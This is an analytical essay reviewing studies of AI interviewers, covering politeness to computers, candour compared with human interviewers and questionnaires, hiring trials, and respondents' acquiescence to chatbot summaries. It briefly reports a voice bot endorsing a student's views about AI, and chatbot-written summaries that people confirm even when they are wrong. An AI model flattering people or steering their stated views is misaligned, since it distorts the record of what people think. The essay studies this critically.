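A student will probably judge a lesson more kindly if the teacher asks about it than if someone else does. *Are people polite to computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999) tested whether people also judge a computer more kindly when that computer asks the questions. This matters for AI interviewers because companies often use them to ask people about AI.

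Heyselaar, who followed the original scripts for the 2023 replication, describes the procedure. A computer first taught each participant 20 facts about American culture, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date. It claimed to choose the facts to suit what the person already knew, but everyone got the same ones. It then gave a 12-question test and told all participants they had got the same eight questions right. As it went through the answers, it praised its own teaching so participants could tell which opinion would be polite. The text never used the word "I" or suggested that the computer had feelings.

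The 30 participants then rated the sessions on 21 items, using adjectives such as "helpful", "friendly" and "fair". Nass and colleagues had some of them do this on the same computer, some on an identical computer elsewhere and some on paper. Those who used the same computer gave higher ratings, and their ratings were also more alike, as one would expect if people were telling similar white lies. Heyselaar quotes averages from the original publication of 5.6 out of 10 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other one. The difference is roughly 1.6 standard deviations, which is very large for such a small change in procedure.

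The pattern was the same in a second study, with another 30 people and a computer that spoke. Nass wrote in Communications of the ACM that the researchers had deliberately chosen expert computer users, who would not think it reasonable to be polite to a machine. The participants firmly denied being polite to the computer.

In Heyselaar's replication, the average was 5.7 on both computers, and the ratings were no more alike on one than on the other. With 132 participants, the study was large enough to rule out an effect a quarter the size of the original. Heyselaar attributes the different result to fading novelty, but a simpler explanation is that the original experiment, with ten people in each group, greatly overestimated the effect. The second study makes it less likely that the original result was pure luck, but it was just as small.

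The novelty explanation is also hard to test, because researchers can decide what counts as new after seeing the results. Heyselaar counts a lost robot that asked people for help in 2016 as new technology, and robots that failed to produce the effect in 2021 as old. Goldstein, Alsiö and Werdenhoff (2002), in *The Media Equation Does Not Always Apply*, had already found that people were not polite towards small computers, which were still fairly unfamiliar at the time.

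Neither the original result nor the failed replication is a good guide to how people treat a chatbot that asks for feedback on itself. Nass's list of features that might trigger politeness includes language, attention to the user, replies that depend on what the user has said, and a role that a person would normally fill. The desktop program had only a little of these features, whereas a language model that interviews people has nearly all of them and can also sound pleased or disappointed with an answer.

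Researchers could adapt the experiment by having people complete a task with a chatbot and then randomly assigning them to rate it in the same chat, in a chat with another company's model or on a web form. Heyselaar's participants may have assumed that the two computers shared their data, so researchers should also tell a random half of each group that the first chatbot will never receive the ratings. If people who are told this still give kinder ratings in the original chat, they are probably being polite. If the difference disappears, they were more likely worried about what the chatbot or its maker would do with a bad review.

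## Language-model interviewers compared with human interviewers

Researchers can now give a human interviewer and a language model the same interview guide and compare what people tell each. Most of these comparisons are small, and they more often measure how much people say than how candid they are. The largest comes from hiring, where applicants have a strong reason to make a good impression.

### Forty-one students and one chat window

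The best-controlled comparison of research interviews is an experiment by Guven and colleagues on how students seek academic help. They randomly assigned 41 students to either one of two trained human interviewers in the next room or a small language model on the researchers' server. All the students typed their answers into the same chat window and knew whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The human and AI interviewers followed the same guide and instructions.

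| Average per interview | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 14 | 31 |
| Characters per answer | 150 | 112 |
| Characters in total | 1,968 | 3,244 |
| Median length in minutes | 28.3 | 28.9 |
| Specificity of answers (1 to 5) | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Relevance of answers (1 to 5) | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Students who skipped a question | 0 of 21 | 5 of 20 |

The AI collected about 65% more text per interview than the human interviewers did, mainly because it was faster. It produced a question in about 3 seconds, while the human interviewers took 39 seconds to read an answer and type the next question. Students wrote somewhat less per answer to the AI, but the difference wasn't significant once the researchers corrected for making nine comparisons. The extra text is therefore better evidence of the interviewer's speed than of the students' openness. Human interviewers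 could ask questions much faster in a spoken interview.

Two coders rated a sample of answers for specificity, without labels showing who had asked the questions. They rated the human interviews slightly higher, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The results are compatible with anything from a human advantage of 0.71 points to an AI advantage of 0.36. An advantage of 0.71 would be large, since interviews within each group typically differed by only about half a point. The experiment could rule out differences in relevance larger than about a tenth of a point, but nearly every answer got the top rating, so that scale could detect only answers that were clearly off-topic.

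Nobody measured candour, and 41 students would have been too few to do it well. With groups of 20 and 21, the 95% margin of error on the difference between them, in standard deviations, is

1.96 × √(1/20 + 1/21) ≈ 0.61

An experiment of this size would miss, about half the time, even an effect as large as the 0.62 that Weisband and Kiesler reported for computers compared with human interviewers. If the interviewers had asked students whether they had ever cheated, and half of all students would admit it to either interviewer, the admission rates in the two groups could still have differed by about 30 percentage points by chance.

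The clearest difference in students' behavior was in how often they skipped questions. Both groups had a skip button, but only students talking to the AI used it, 22 times in total. The AI asked more questions, but that doesn't fully explain the gap, because the same skip rate would have produced about ten skips in the human interviews. Guven and colleagues suggest that refusing a machine may feel less rude, that students may have treated the AI interview more like a survey, or that the AI's repeated probes became tedious. Only five students skipped questions, too few to tell which explanation is right.

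If refusing to answer a machine feels less rude than refusing a person, skipping a question may sometimes be a sign of candour. A student who doesn't want to explain why she never asked for help can skip an AI interviewer's question, but she might give a human interviewer an invented excuse that misleads the researcher.

The design also limits how far the results apply to human interviewers in general. There were only two, neither was an expert, and they could not use their face, voice or a friendly opening to build trust. The researchers discarded four AI interviews from the first day, when the system repeated questions and in one case produced long irrelevant passages. Their conclusions were the same without that day, but they apply to the AI only when it was working properly. The model was also far weaker than the best ones available in 2026.

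### Was it the first comparison?

In 2024, Wuttke and colleagues randomly assigned students to AI or human interviews and had coders rate the answers. They described their comparison as a first, but it included only six human interviews and five AI ones, so the later experiment by Guven and colleagues is a substantial improvement. Guven and colleagues followed the 2024 study's approach to scoring specificity, yet they also describe their experiment as the first direct comparison of the quality of data from AI-led and human-led interviews, which is incorrect. The paper on the *AInterviewer* platform reports the same experiment with the same students, so it adds no further evidence.

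The two studies found opposite differences in answer length. In the 2024 study, students gave the AI about 52 words per answer and the human interviewers about 33, whereas in the later experiment, answers to the AI were shorter than answers to the humans. The number of follow-up questions may be the reason. The 2024 AI often failed to ask one when an answer was surprising or unclear, so students may have said everything at once. The later AI asked more than twice as many questions as the humans did, which spread the same story over more, shorter answers. The 2024 students also mostly typed to the AI but spoke to the humans, and with eleven interviews, the difference could reflect how talkative the individual students were.

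Students in the 2024 study were equally satisfied with both kinds of interview, but they found the AI less interesting and were less keen to be interviewed by it again. Coders judged their answers to the AI to be a little less engaged and less specific. The two studies give no evidence that an AI gets more detailed answers than a person does, and they don't rule out that it gets noticeably less detailed ones.

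### Less pressure to impress, and less to explain

Some smaller studies asked people how comfortable they felt with an AI interviewer, which is a closer measure of candour than word count. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 15 university students talked to a voice bot about their use of AI, and a human researcher then asked them about the interview. Five said they had felt more comfortable or more willing to share because they didn't feel watched or judged. One, who spoke English as a second language, liked that the bot never seemed confused.

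A researcher stayed on the video call with the students and played the bot's voice through a shared screen. If the students still felt less judged, it may have been because nobody visibly reacted to them. This would fit the laboratory finding that people disclose more to a voice without a face.

Others had less reason to make an effort because no one was listening. One student didn't feel the need to go deep into every answer, and the bot asked for an example or further detail in only about 5% of its turns. It also sometimes endorsed ideas instead of just acknowledging them. For example, it told a student that AI could definitely speed up learning and even improve accuracy in some fields. That might make it harder for a student to express doubts about AI, although this one went on to list several drawbacks.

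Some students were sceptical of AI interviewers. Several brought up job interviews, although nobody had mentioned hiring. One thought a company that used an AI interviewer hadn't had time to sit down with applicants, and another said it would leave "a bad taste in their mouth". A third was uneasy about how much the system might be monitoring. But one student thought an AI might be fairer, because human interviewers can favour people they have something in common with. The students were only imagining these interviews, and they were talking to one of the people who had built the bot, which may have softened their criticism.

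In *AI Telephone Surveying*, an AI conducted the survey calls, and a human interviewer later phoned people to ask about the experience. After the second wave, six of the 24 people reached said they had been more comfortable with the AI than they would have been with a person. The true share could be higher, since some people may not have wanted to tell a human caller that they preferred an AI. It could also be lower, because the follow-up excluded the 29 people who answered but hung up during the introduction, when they learned that an AI was calling. People hang up on human interviewers too, and the study had no human-led group for comparison.

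The telephone team also noticed a couple of respondents giving the same answer to a series of questions without listening to each one in full. The team suspects that people feel less accountable to an AI, much as Zhang and colleagues' students felt less obliged to elaborate. If so, an AI interviewer could reduce social desirability bias and increase careless answering at the same time. Comparing only how flattering the answers were would miss the careless answering.

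*MimiTalk* (Liu and Yu, 2025) comes closest to comparing candour directly. Ten academic researchers were interviewed about using AI in their work, with a human or an AI asking the questions, and reviewers read the transcripts without knowing which had asked them. Interviewees seemed franker with the AI about sensitive subjects such as academic integrity and unethical uses of AI. The interviews with humans contained more specific accounts of bad experiences and paid more attention to cultural and emotional matters.

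When asked how far they trusted AI-generated academic content, people generally gave figures of 40% to 80% to the AI interviewer and 30% to 70% to the human interviewers. Liu and Yu suggest that the AI created a more neutral setting, but people may also have been too polite to criticise AI to an AI. The difference may also come from who was interviewed, since one person can change the result in a sample of ten researchers. Liu and Yu describe the researchers in one place as having had both kinds of interview and in another as having had one or the other. The people quoted from the human interviews include a philosopher who distrusted AI after it misattributed an article, and those quoted from the AI interviews include a specialist in speech recognition.

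The same paper compares 121 AI interviews with 1,271 human-led media interviews, but the interviewees and topics were different. In the raw figures, interviewees used a more varied vocabulary with the AI. After Liu and Yu matched the interviews on length and topic, the difference reversed. Because the result depends so heavily on the matching, it is weak evidence of how an AI interviewer affects people.

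Two larger studies do not isolate the effect of replacing a human interviewer with an AI. Ivey, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *InterviewPlayground*, used five AI interviewers to interview 450 people about obesity, Asian American identity or AI at work. They measured how often the AI asked leading questions and how comfortable people felt, but compared the AIs only with one another. *AI-Mediated Employee Voice and Performance* (2026) describes a randomised study of about 2,000 consultants at one firm, in which some have a conversation with an AI, some get a survey run by people, and some get neither. Any difference between the first two groups could be due to the AI or to having a conversation at all. A direct test of social desirability bias would need human and AI interviewers to ask the same open questions, including some that invite flattering answers researchers can check.

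### Seventy thousand job applications

Studies of job interviews have much bigger samples and real outcomes. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment company filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants to a human recruiter, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. The AI followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and identified itself as an AI at the start. In every group, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and a standardised test before deciding, and applicants knew this.

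The company received 70,884 applications. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, the researchers randomised 67,056 of them, and the main comparison between AI and human interviewers covers 53,660.

After an AI interview, 9.73% of applicants received an offer, compared with 8.70% after a human interview, a 12% increase. Applicants assigned to the AI were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay at least a month. The company's recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse on interview quality, offers and retention.

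The AI interviews seem to have led to better matches between people and jobs. Among applicants who accepted an offer, those the AI had interviewed were 6% more likely to start and 6% more likely to be there a month later. If the offer rate had risen only because recruiters were more lenient with people the AI had interviewed, the additional hires would be people they would normally have rejected, and one would expect them to leave sooner. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in a revised version, add that the workers were no less productive. In Chicago Booth Review's *AI Job Interviews Lead to Better Outcomes*, Jabarian says the retention advantage lasted up to four months.

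Jabarian thinks the AI led to better matches because it is more consistent, which helps candidates show what they are really like. But matches can improve without candidates being more candid. The AI covered more topics on average, and 42% of its interviews met the researchers' standard for a comprehensive interview, compared with 39% of the human ones. An applicant who is equally guarded with both interviewers will still reveal more to the one that asks about more topics. The interviews also ended with details of the job, so some people may have realised in time that it wasn't for them.

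The recruiters' behaviour may also explain part of the result. They reviewed interviews the AI had conducted, but the only human-led interviews they judged were their own. Someone listening to a recording can concentrate on the answers without having to keep the conversation going. Recruiters also gave less weight to the interview score and more to the language test when the AI had done the interviewing. Some of the improvement in hiring could therefore come from recruiters relying more on the test, rather than from anything applicants told the AI.

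Applicants reported similar comfort and stress with the AI and human interviewers, but found the AI less natural. Reports of gender discrimination fell from 5.98% with human interviewers to 3.30% with the AI. Since humans made the hiring decisions in both groups, this difference probably comes from how the interview felt. A woman who doesn't expect the interviewer to discriminate against her might speak more freely about her plans, but the experiment didn't test that. In the AI group, 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and 7% of interviews had technical difficulties.

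When the researchers offered a choice, 78% of applicants picked the AI. This does not necessarily show that people trust it with the truth, because applicants with lower test scores were more likely to choose it, perhaps thinking it would be easier to impress. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*, which summarises a related paper by Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi, also treats the choice as strategic. Applicants who know that employers consider the choice can use it to try to make a good impression. In the paper's model, weaker applicants do worse when employers consider the choice than they would if the company assigned interviewers at random.

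### An AI that asks and an AI that judges

The hiring experiment changed who asked the questions, while humans judged the answers. Other experiments change the judge instead. In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) told people that either an AI or a human would assess them, then had them describe themselves on written scales. Nobody interviewed them, so any difference must come from what they believed about the judge.

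People presented themselves as more analytical to an AI than to a human. In one experiment, 513 participants imagined applying to a college and rated how they would approach an unspecified task. On a 7-point scale of analytical thinking, they averaged 6.00 when an AI was to assess them and 5.59 when a human was. They also described themselves as less intuitive to the AI. Most thought an AI would value analytical qualities more than a human would, and those who believed this most strongly tended to adjust their answers accordingly.

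The effect also appeared in a sample chosen to represent the US population, and among 278 freelancers applying for a real job planning an event. On a scale where 7 meant strongly analytical, the freelancers rated themselves 4.41 when an AI would judge them and 4.02 when a human would. However, the researchers couldn't guarantee that assignment was random on the freelancing site, and the application invited people to convince the AI or the recruiter.

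In a further experiment, some people described themselves without being assessed. Those who expected an AI judge called themselves more analytical than either this group or those who expected a human judge. When participants returned at least four days later, people who switched from a human judge to an AI described themselves as more analytical than before, and those who switched the other way described themselves as less so. If the unassessed answers are the closest available to a true description, the AI judge made people's answers less accurate. But people who expected an AI judge might have been answering a different question, such as how they work when they are trying hard.

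The shift between the AI and human judges was a modest 0.26 standard deviations, but it would matter near a strict cut-off. Suppose scores follow a normal distribution and an employer accepts anyone who scores more than one standard deviation above the average under a human judge. About 15.9% would pass with a human judge. If an AI judge raises everyone's score by 0.26 standard deviations, 23.0% would pass, and 31% of those would have failed with a human. PsyPost (2026) reports a similar result from the researchers' own simulation, in which more than a quarter of those who met a strict cut-off under AI assessment fell short under human assessment.

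If all applicants shifted their answers equally, an employer could correct for it by raising the cut-off. But some will adjust more than others, so those who guess what the judge wants will rank above equally qualified people who answer plainly.

How people present themselves to an AI judge seems to depend on what they think it will reward. PsyPost describes two variations in which participants first imagined a program with a deep understanding of emotion and wrote down why a machine might be good at reading feelings. The shift towards appearing analytical disappeared, and some participants presented themselves as less analytical than people with a human judge. As people get used to chatbots that sound warm and sympathetic, they may start exaggerating their feelings instead of their logic.

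Some hiring systems use AI both to interview applicants and to assess them. In *Better Together* (2025), an AI interviewed applicants and wrote a report on their skills for human recruiters. Recruiters who saw the report chose candidates with weaker résumés but skills that the AI rated more highly. If applicants answered differently in such an interview, it would be hard to tell whether they were reacting to the AI interviewer or to the report it would write. Only 1,108 of the 4,323 people invited completed the interview, so those who did may have been unusually keen on the job.

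| Study | Who asks | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| Guven and colleagues | Human or AI | Nobody |
| Jabarian and Henkel | Human or AI | Human recruiter |
| Goergen and colleagues | Written scales | Human or AI |
| *Better Together* | AI | Human recruiter with an AI's report |

The distinction also matters for Dukanovic and Krpan's finding that chatbots' assessments were less flattering than those from personality tests. The applicants may have been no more candid with the chatbots, but less sure what to exaggerate. On a personality test, they can see that agreeing with "I am reliable" looks good. When a chatbot infers reliability from a conversation, they may not know which remarks will count.

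None of the four studies in the table varies the interviewer and the judge independently. An experiment could do this with four groups, pairing a human or AI interviewer with a human or AI judge. If people adapt mainly to the judge, the two groups with an AI judge should give similar answers whoever interviewed them. If the interviewer matters more, the two groups with a human interviewer should give similar answers whoever judges them later. The two effects might also interact, for example if people exaggerate only when both the interviewer and the judge are AI.

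### What stakes do to candour

In a research interview, people risk little more than looking foolish. A job interview adds a reward for the right answers. Suppose a man lost his last job for being late too often. When an interviewer asks why he left, he will probably hide it if

gain from a better impression + embarrassment avoided > risk of being caught + discomfort at deceiving the listener

In a study of unemployment, a man who was dismissed from a job risks little beyond embarrassment by admitting it. Replacing a human interviewer with an AI reduces the embarrassment, so he may well tell the truth. If he is applying for a job, a recruiter will hear his answer afterwards, and he could still lose the offer. He therefore has almost as much reason to hide the dismissal from an AI as from a human interviewer.

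An AI interviewer could make a job applicant less honest, because many people find it unpleasant to lie to somebody's face and may find it easier to lie to a machine. Zhou and colleagues found that people are less generous to artificial agents, which makes this plausible but doesn't test it. If an AI reduces both embarrassment and discomfort at lying, it could make people more candid in research and less candid in job applications, even if they feel the same about the AI in both.

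There is little evidence on how much stakes change people's answers. Goergen and colleagues found some evidence that the shift towards analytical answers was stronger among unemployed people, who presumably have more at stake in an application, but the result was only marginally significant. The shift among freelancers seeking real work was about 0.25 standard deviations, no larger than in most of the imagined applications. So people adapt to an AI judge even in imagined applications, and it is unclear how much more they adapt when the stakes are real.

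One advantage of studying candour in hiring is that employers can check some of what applicants say. Applicants in Jabarian and Henkel's experiment took a language test after the interview. In a similar trial, interviewers could ask applicants to rate their own English before the test. If those who spoke to the AI overrated themselves more, relative to their scores, than those who spoke to a human, they were either less candid or had a more inflated view of their English. Researchers could also check the employment dates applicants give, since people are less likely to be honestly mistaken about those by several years.

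Interviews about values have no such test, but people may bring habits from hiring into them. The students in Zhang and colleagues' study thought of job interviews even though the researcher had told them there were no right answers. Someone who half expects an assessment, and who thinks an AI prefers logic, might justify what she wants instead of just saying it. The bookkeeper might talk about the efficiency of automated invoicing and leave out her children. Researchers could look for this by asking people afterwards what they thought the interview was for and whether anyone was evaluating them, then comparing the interview answers of those who felt assessed with everyone else's. Because people who feel assessed may also differ in what they value, it would be better to tell a randomly chosen half explicitly that nobody will score them.

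## Language-model interviewers compared with questionnaires

Few researchers could afford to have humans interview thousands of people, so an AI interviewer usually replaces a questionnaire. People answer both without a human listening, so they should gain the same candour from answering alone. The AI adds follow-up questions, which in randomised trials get people to write more and give more reasons. But some people also change their answers afterwards, and nearly everyone agrees with the AI's account of what they said, even when it is probably wrong.

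### More words and more reasons

Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025), in *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*, recruited 2,243 American adults from an online panel in December 2024. They asked whether undocumented immigrants should have a way to stay in the country legally, and whether higher tariffs would be good or bad for the United States. The closed questions had seven possible answers, such as "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". The researchers randomly assigned people to five groups:

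- closed questions only
- each closed question, then a fixed request to explain why they held that position
- each closed question, then an AI interview about the answer
- an AI interview on each issue, then the closed question
- AI interviews only

The researchers told the AI to ask at most three follow-up questions per issue and to avoid suggesting answers. It drew about 70 more words on immigration and 57 more on tariffs than the fixed "why" question did, which more than doubled the length of the answers. Because longer answers can be repetitive, the researchers also used a language model to identify the separate reasons people gave. The AI interviews produced 0.75 more reasons per person on immigration and 0.63 more on tariffs.

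Some of this gain may come from asking more questions, whether or not they are well chosen. The form had only one "why" question per issue, so a fairer comparison would give it several fixed follow-ups. *Conversations at Scale* (Geiecke and Jaravel, 2025) describes an experiment close to this, in which Cuevas and colleagues compared a language-model interviewer with one that asked the same follow-up questions whatever people said. People were more satisfied with the adaptive interviewer, but their answers were no richer.

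Question order also affected which reasons people gave. Supporters of tariffs were more likely to mention domestic production if the AI interview followed the closed question, and more likely to mention protecting jobs if the interview came first. A ranking of tariff supporters' concerns based on the transcripts could therefore depend on when the interview took place.

People who started with the AI took a median of 14.5 minutes, compared with under 7 minutes for those who got only closed questions, although everyone received the same $3. People in the AI groups rated their satisfaction only 0.06 points lower on a seven-point scale, a difference that could be due to chance. Dislike of ordinary surveys, which one respondent called "bubble hell", may explain why many didn't mind the extra time.

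### Whether explaining an opinion changes it

After some questions about personality and politics, people answered the two closed questions again. Austin and colleagues used the repeated answers to test for reactivity, and in particular for polarisation, meaning a move towards the ends of the scale. For each person, they calculated

shift = distance from the midpoint afterwards − distance from the midpoint before

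Someone who moves from "somewhat agree" to "agree" scores 1, because their answer goes from one step away from the midpoint to two. A move from "agree" to "disagree" scores 0, even though the person has changed sides, because both answers are two steps from the midpoint. Scores can range from −3 to 3.

The table compares two groups with the people who got only closed questions. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

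| Difference from closed questions only | Fixed "why" question | AI follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Shift towards the extremes, immigration | 0.057 (−0.003 to 0.114) | 0.064 (0.007 to 0.123) |
| Shift towards the extremes, tariffs | 0.024 (−0.018 to 0.066) | 0.045 (0.02 to 0.090) |
| Changed their answer, immigration | 6 points (2 to 11) | 13 points (9 to 18) |
| Changed their answer, tariffs | 3 points (−1 to 7) | 8 points (4 to 11) |

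The AI's polarising effect was small. On immigration, the shift of 0.064 is equivalent to one person in 16 moving a single step outwards while nobody else moved. On tariffs, it is equivalent to one person in 22 doing so. Both estimates are uncertain. The immigration interval almost reaches zero, and the tariff interval is so lopsided that its lower end may be a misprint for 0.002.

It is doubtful that the AI itself caused this shift. On immigration, a single "why" question had nearly the same effect. The AI's effect just reaches statistical significance and the "why" question's just misses it, but they differ by only 0.007, with a margin of error of about 0.06. Justifying an opinion is therefore probably enough to explain most of the shift on immigration. The gap on tariffs is larger but could also be due to chance. *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* (IDEA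 at The Ohio State University, 2025), a press summary of the experiment, attributes the shift to the AI interview and leaves out the result for the "why" question.

The AI seems to have made people's answers less stable. It increased the share of people who changed their immigration answer by 13 percentage points, about twice as much as the "why" question did. It is unlikely that this happened mainly because the AI argued with people, because a language model that checked the transcripts flagged the AI for pushing back in only about 5% of interviews, and many of those cases were harmless, such as requests for an example. People may have changed their answers because they had spent longer thinking about the issue.

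People who talked to the AI before seeing the closed question were more supportive of letting undocumented immigrants stay, by 0.35 points on the seven-point scale (0.13 to 0.57). There was no such effect on tariffs. No group wrote an explanation without the AI before the closed question, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of explaining. The people who started with the AI also read a different prompt afterwards, which asked them to summarise their thoughts now that they had talked the issue through. Whatever the cause, a study that interviews everyone first would include this shift in all of its results, and a larger sample wouldn't remove it.

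An answer that someone changes after an interview may be better than the original. Someone who clicks "somewhat agree" without much thought may discover while explaining it that she agrees strongly. Or she may have defended her position and now feel committed to it. If she had no settled opinion and formed one during the conversation, neither answer is the true one. Asking again a week later would show whether the new answers last, but Austin and colleagues asked again in the same session. They also cite work by Blumenau in which giving reasons had only limited effects on political attitudes.

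Austin and colleagues found little evidence that the effects differed between groups, which offers some reassurance about comparing them. They ran 588 checks for differences by characteristics such as party, education and personality. Only 22 gave an interval that excluded zero, fewer than the 29 or so expected by chance. However, the experiment was not large enough to detect small differences.

### Saying yes to the chatbot's summary

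An AI interviewer can also affect the record of what someone thinks by summarising their answers. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (Barari, Angbazo and colleagues, 2025; published in *Survey Research Methods*, August 2026) tested this at NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. The study randomly assigned 1,800 Americans to one of three versions of a survey about the country's most important problem, the economy, their main source of news and their job. The first version had no follow-up questions. In the second, a chatbot asked people to say more about their answers. In the third, the chatbot sorted each answer into a category, such as "cost of living", and asked whether it had understood correctly.

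Asking people to say more had much the same benefits as in the Ohio State experiment. The chatbot's follow-ups made answers about national problems and the economy more specific and more likely to include an explanation, but not more relevant or complete, according to coders who didn't know which version each answer came from. The added text mostly used the same words as other people's answers, so people may have expanded on familiar points more often than they raised new ones.

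These interviews took six minutes on average, compared with three for the version without follow-ups. People rated them slightly worse for ease, frustration and satisfaction, by less than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. These ratings probably understate how much worse the experience was, since people who gave up never rated the survey. In one of the two chatbot versions, 88 people dropped out, compared with 43 in the version without follow-ups, but the paper is inconsistent about which chatbot version it was.

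The result was more worrying for the version that asked people to confirm a category. Respondents almost always said yes, but human coders who read a sample of 100 answers to each question disagreed with the chatbot much more often than the respondents did.

| Question | Respondents confirmed the category | Coders agreed with the category |
|---|---|---|
| Most important national problem | 96% | 80% |
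| Whether the economy is good or bad | 96% | 91% |
| Reasons for that view of the economy | 96% | 67% |
| Main source of news | 93% | 61% |
| Occupation | 92% | 78% |

Barari and colleagues attribute the gap to acquiescence. A rough calculation shows how strong it would have to be. Suppose that a share *c* of the chatbot's categories are right and that people confirm all of these, along with a share *y* of the wrong ones. Then

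share confirmed = *c* + (1 − *c*)*y*

For the reasons people gave about the economy, the coders' figure suggests that *c* is 0.667. For 96.2% of the categories to be confirmed, people would have to accept about 89% of the wrong ones (*y* ≈ 0.89). The same calculation gives 82% for news sources and 58% for whether the economy is good or bad. The researcher would then learn very little from a yes. A category for someone's economic reasons would have a 67% chance of being right before the person confirmed it and 69% afterwards.

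The coders may have been wrong in some of these cases, because they saw only the text, whereas respondents knew what they had meant. A man who typed "TV" and watches his local station would be right to confirm "local TV", even if the coders saw no evidence for it. But respondents also chose "none of the above" less than 5% of the time, while coders used it for 10% to 40% of answers. Researchers could measure acquiescence more directly by having the chatbot suggest a wrong category to randomly chosen respondents and counting how many accept it.

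The mistakes in this survey were probably minor, because people who rejected a category often picked a similar one instead, such as inflation rather than jobs. The chatbot used a version of GPT-3, and a current model would make fewer errors. But a better model wouldn't make people more willing to correct the remaining errors, and they might check its summaries less carefully because the summaries are usually right.

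Acquiescence matters more when the summary is about values. An outsider can check whether a category fits somebody's job, but only the respondent can say what matters most to her, and she may not be sure. If a chatbot tells the bookkeeper that time with her children seems to matter most to her and she says yes, the transcript contains a ranking that the AI came up with. A later reader would see that she confirmed the ranking, and might trust it more than anything she said unprompted.

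The AI's version may also be better written than hers, which could make it more persuasive. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) describes an experiment in which people wrote a paragraph about their opinion and then edited an AI-generated version until they were satisfied with it. They preferred the AI version in 63% of 4,503 cases, and in about half of those they said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did. Their approval doesn't show whether the AI expressed what they had been trying to say or whether they liked the better-written opinion and took it for their own.

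Barari and colleagues suggest replacing the yes-or-no question with a list of categories in which the chatbot's choice is only a suggestion. An interview about values could similarly offer two summaries that rank the person's concerns differently and ask which is closer to their view. Agreeing would then no longer be the easiest response, although the AI would still have written both summaries.

### How well people felt represented

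Researchers often judge an AI interview by asking people how well it captured their views. Geiecke and Jaravel did this in an August 2024 experiment with 466 Americans. They randomly assigned participants to an interview with GPT-4o or a form with three empty text fields, and asked both groups what made their lives meaningful.

People wrote an average of 460 words in the interview and 190 on the form. On a scale from 1 to 4 for how well each summarised their sources of meaning, they rated the interview 3.58 and the form 3.45. The difference of 0.13 has a margin of error of about 0.12, so people felt at most a little better represented by the interview, despite writing more than twice as much. The AI asked for the interview rating during the conversation, so politeness could account for some of the difference.

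After the interview, 52% of people said they could clearly pinpoint what gave their life meaning, compared with 41% after the form. Geiecke and Jaravel conclude that the interview made people's thoughts clearer. This is also a kind of reactivity, because the interview changed how settled people's views were, or at least how settled they felt.

The two methods also gave somewhat different results about what people value. A language model identified work as a major source of meaning in 31% of the interviews but only 22% of the written answers. The follow-up questions may have reminded people of something important that they would otherwise have left out. But a longer conversation also gives people more chances to mention things that matter less to them, and the model may have counted some of these as major.

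Two sociology PhD students compared 20 pairs of interviews and written answers. Geiecke and Jaravel had matched the longest interview with the longest written answer and so on, which left the interviews much longer than the answers. In 30 of the students' 40 judgments, the interview gave a deeper understanding of the person. The written answer was better in only one, and that answer was the longest in the sample.

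Other sociologists graded AI interviews on several topics against what a human expert could have achieved by text chat, on a scale where 3 out of 5 meant an average expert. Across 40 grades, the AI averaged 2.95 and never got a 5. In a later round that included human interviewers, transcripts of spoken AI interviews averaged 3.9, face-to-face human interviews 3.6, typed AI interviews 3.2 and typed human interviews 2.8. Each kind of interview received only 15 to 17 grades, so the differences between adjacent averages could easily be due to chance. The graders judged the interviewer's skill and how much it learned, but they couldn't tell whether respondents were honest.

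One respondent said, "I felt like I could be more truthful", and others said they hadn't felt judged. Respondents usually made such comments when asked whether they would prefer an AI or a human next time, so the comments don't show that the AI had any advantage over a form.

Geiecke and Jaravel also interviewed 422 French voters shortly before the 2024 legislative election. Comparing the interviews with the election result could, in principle, show whether people hide unpopular choices from an AI. Among participants who planned to vote, 14% supported the far right, compared with 29% of actual voters. But the participants were younger and poorer than the population, and 66% of those who planned to vote supported the left, so the sample probably explains much of the gap.

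### Speaking and typing

People say much more when they speak to an AI than when they type. In Wuttke and colleagues' 2026 study of attitudes to migration, spoken interviews averaged 609 words and typed ones 300, even though the typed interviews took longer. Across the 252 interviews in *Vocal vs. typed responses in AI-Moderated Interviews* (Valli, 2026), spoken answers had 236% more words than typed ones.

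Valli's spoken interviews were more than three times as long as the typed ones but covered only 28% more themes, so each theme took about 2.6 times as many words. Researchers who measured disclosure by word count would have concluded that voice made people far more open, but participants said they were about equally willing to open up by voice and by text.

In Valli's study, 55% of participants preferred text to voice, for comfort and privacy. People who answer aloud may worry about being overheard at home or having their voice recorded, so voice could make them more talkative but less candid. Neither study tested this by asking about something people would want to hide.

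Wuttke and colleagues let a third of their participants choose between voice and text, and most picked text. Many of the people assigned to voice never finished. Only 56% of those using voice had no difficulty giving answers, compared with 79% of those typing. The researchers lost about a quarter of all records because participants had to copy an identification number by hand. They analysed 571 of the 1,039 people they had randomly assigned, so their results describe people who were willing and able to complete an AI interview.

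A large majority of these people said the AI interview had captured their views much better than the standard survey they completed afterwards, and they found it more engaging. But even in this group, many said they would prefer the survey next time, especially if they had typed their answers. Typing is tiring, and answers in the typed interviews became shorter after about the tenth exchange. People who had themselves chosen to answer by voice strongly preferred the AI interview.

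This seems to conflict with Geiecke and Jaravel's finding that 76% of people who had talked to the AI would not have preferred open text fields. The results probably differ because the AI interview was compared with different alternatives. With an empty text field, people have to write a small essay without help, and some of Geiecke and Jaravel's participants called that daunting or compared it to a school assignment. In a standard survey, people mostly tick boxes. They may like an AI interview better than writing alone but still find it more work than ticking boxes.

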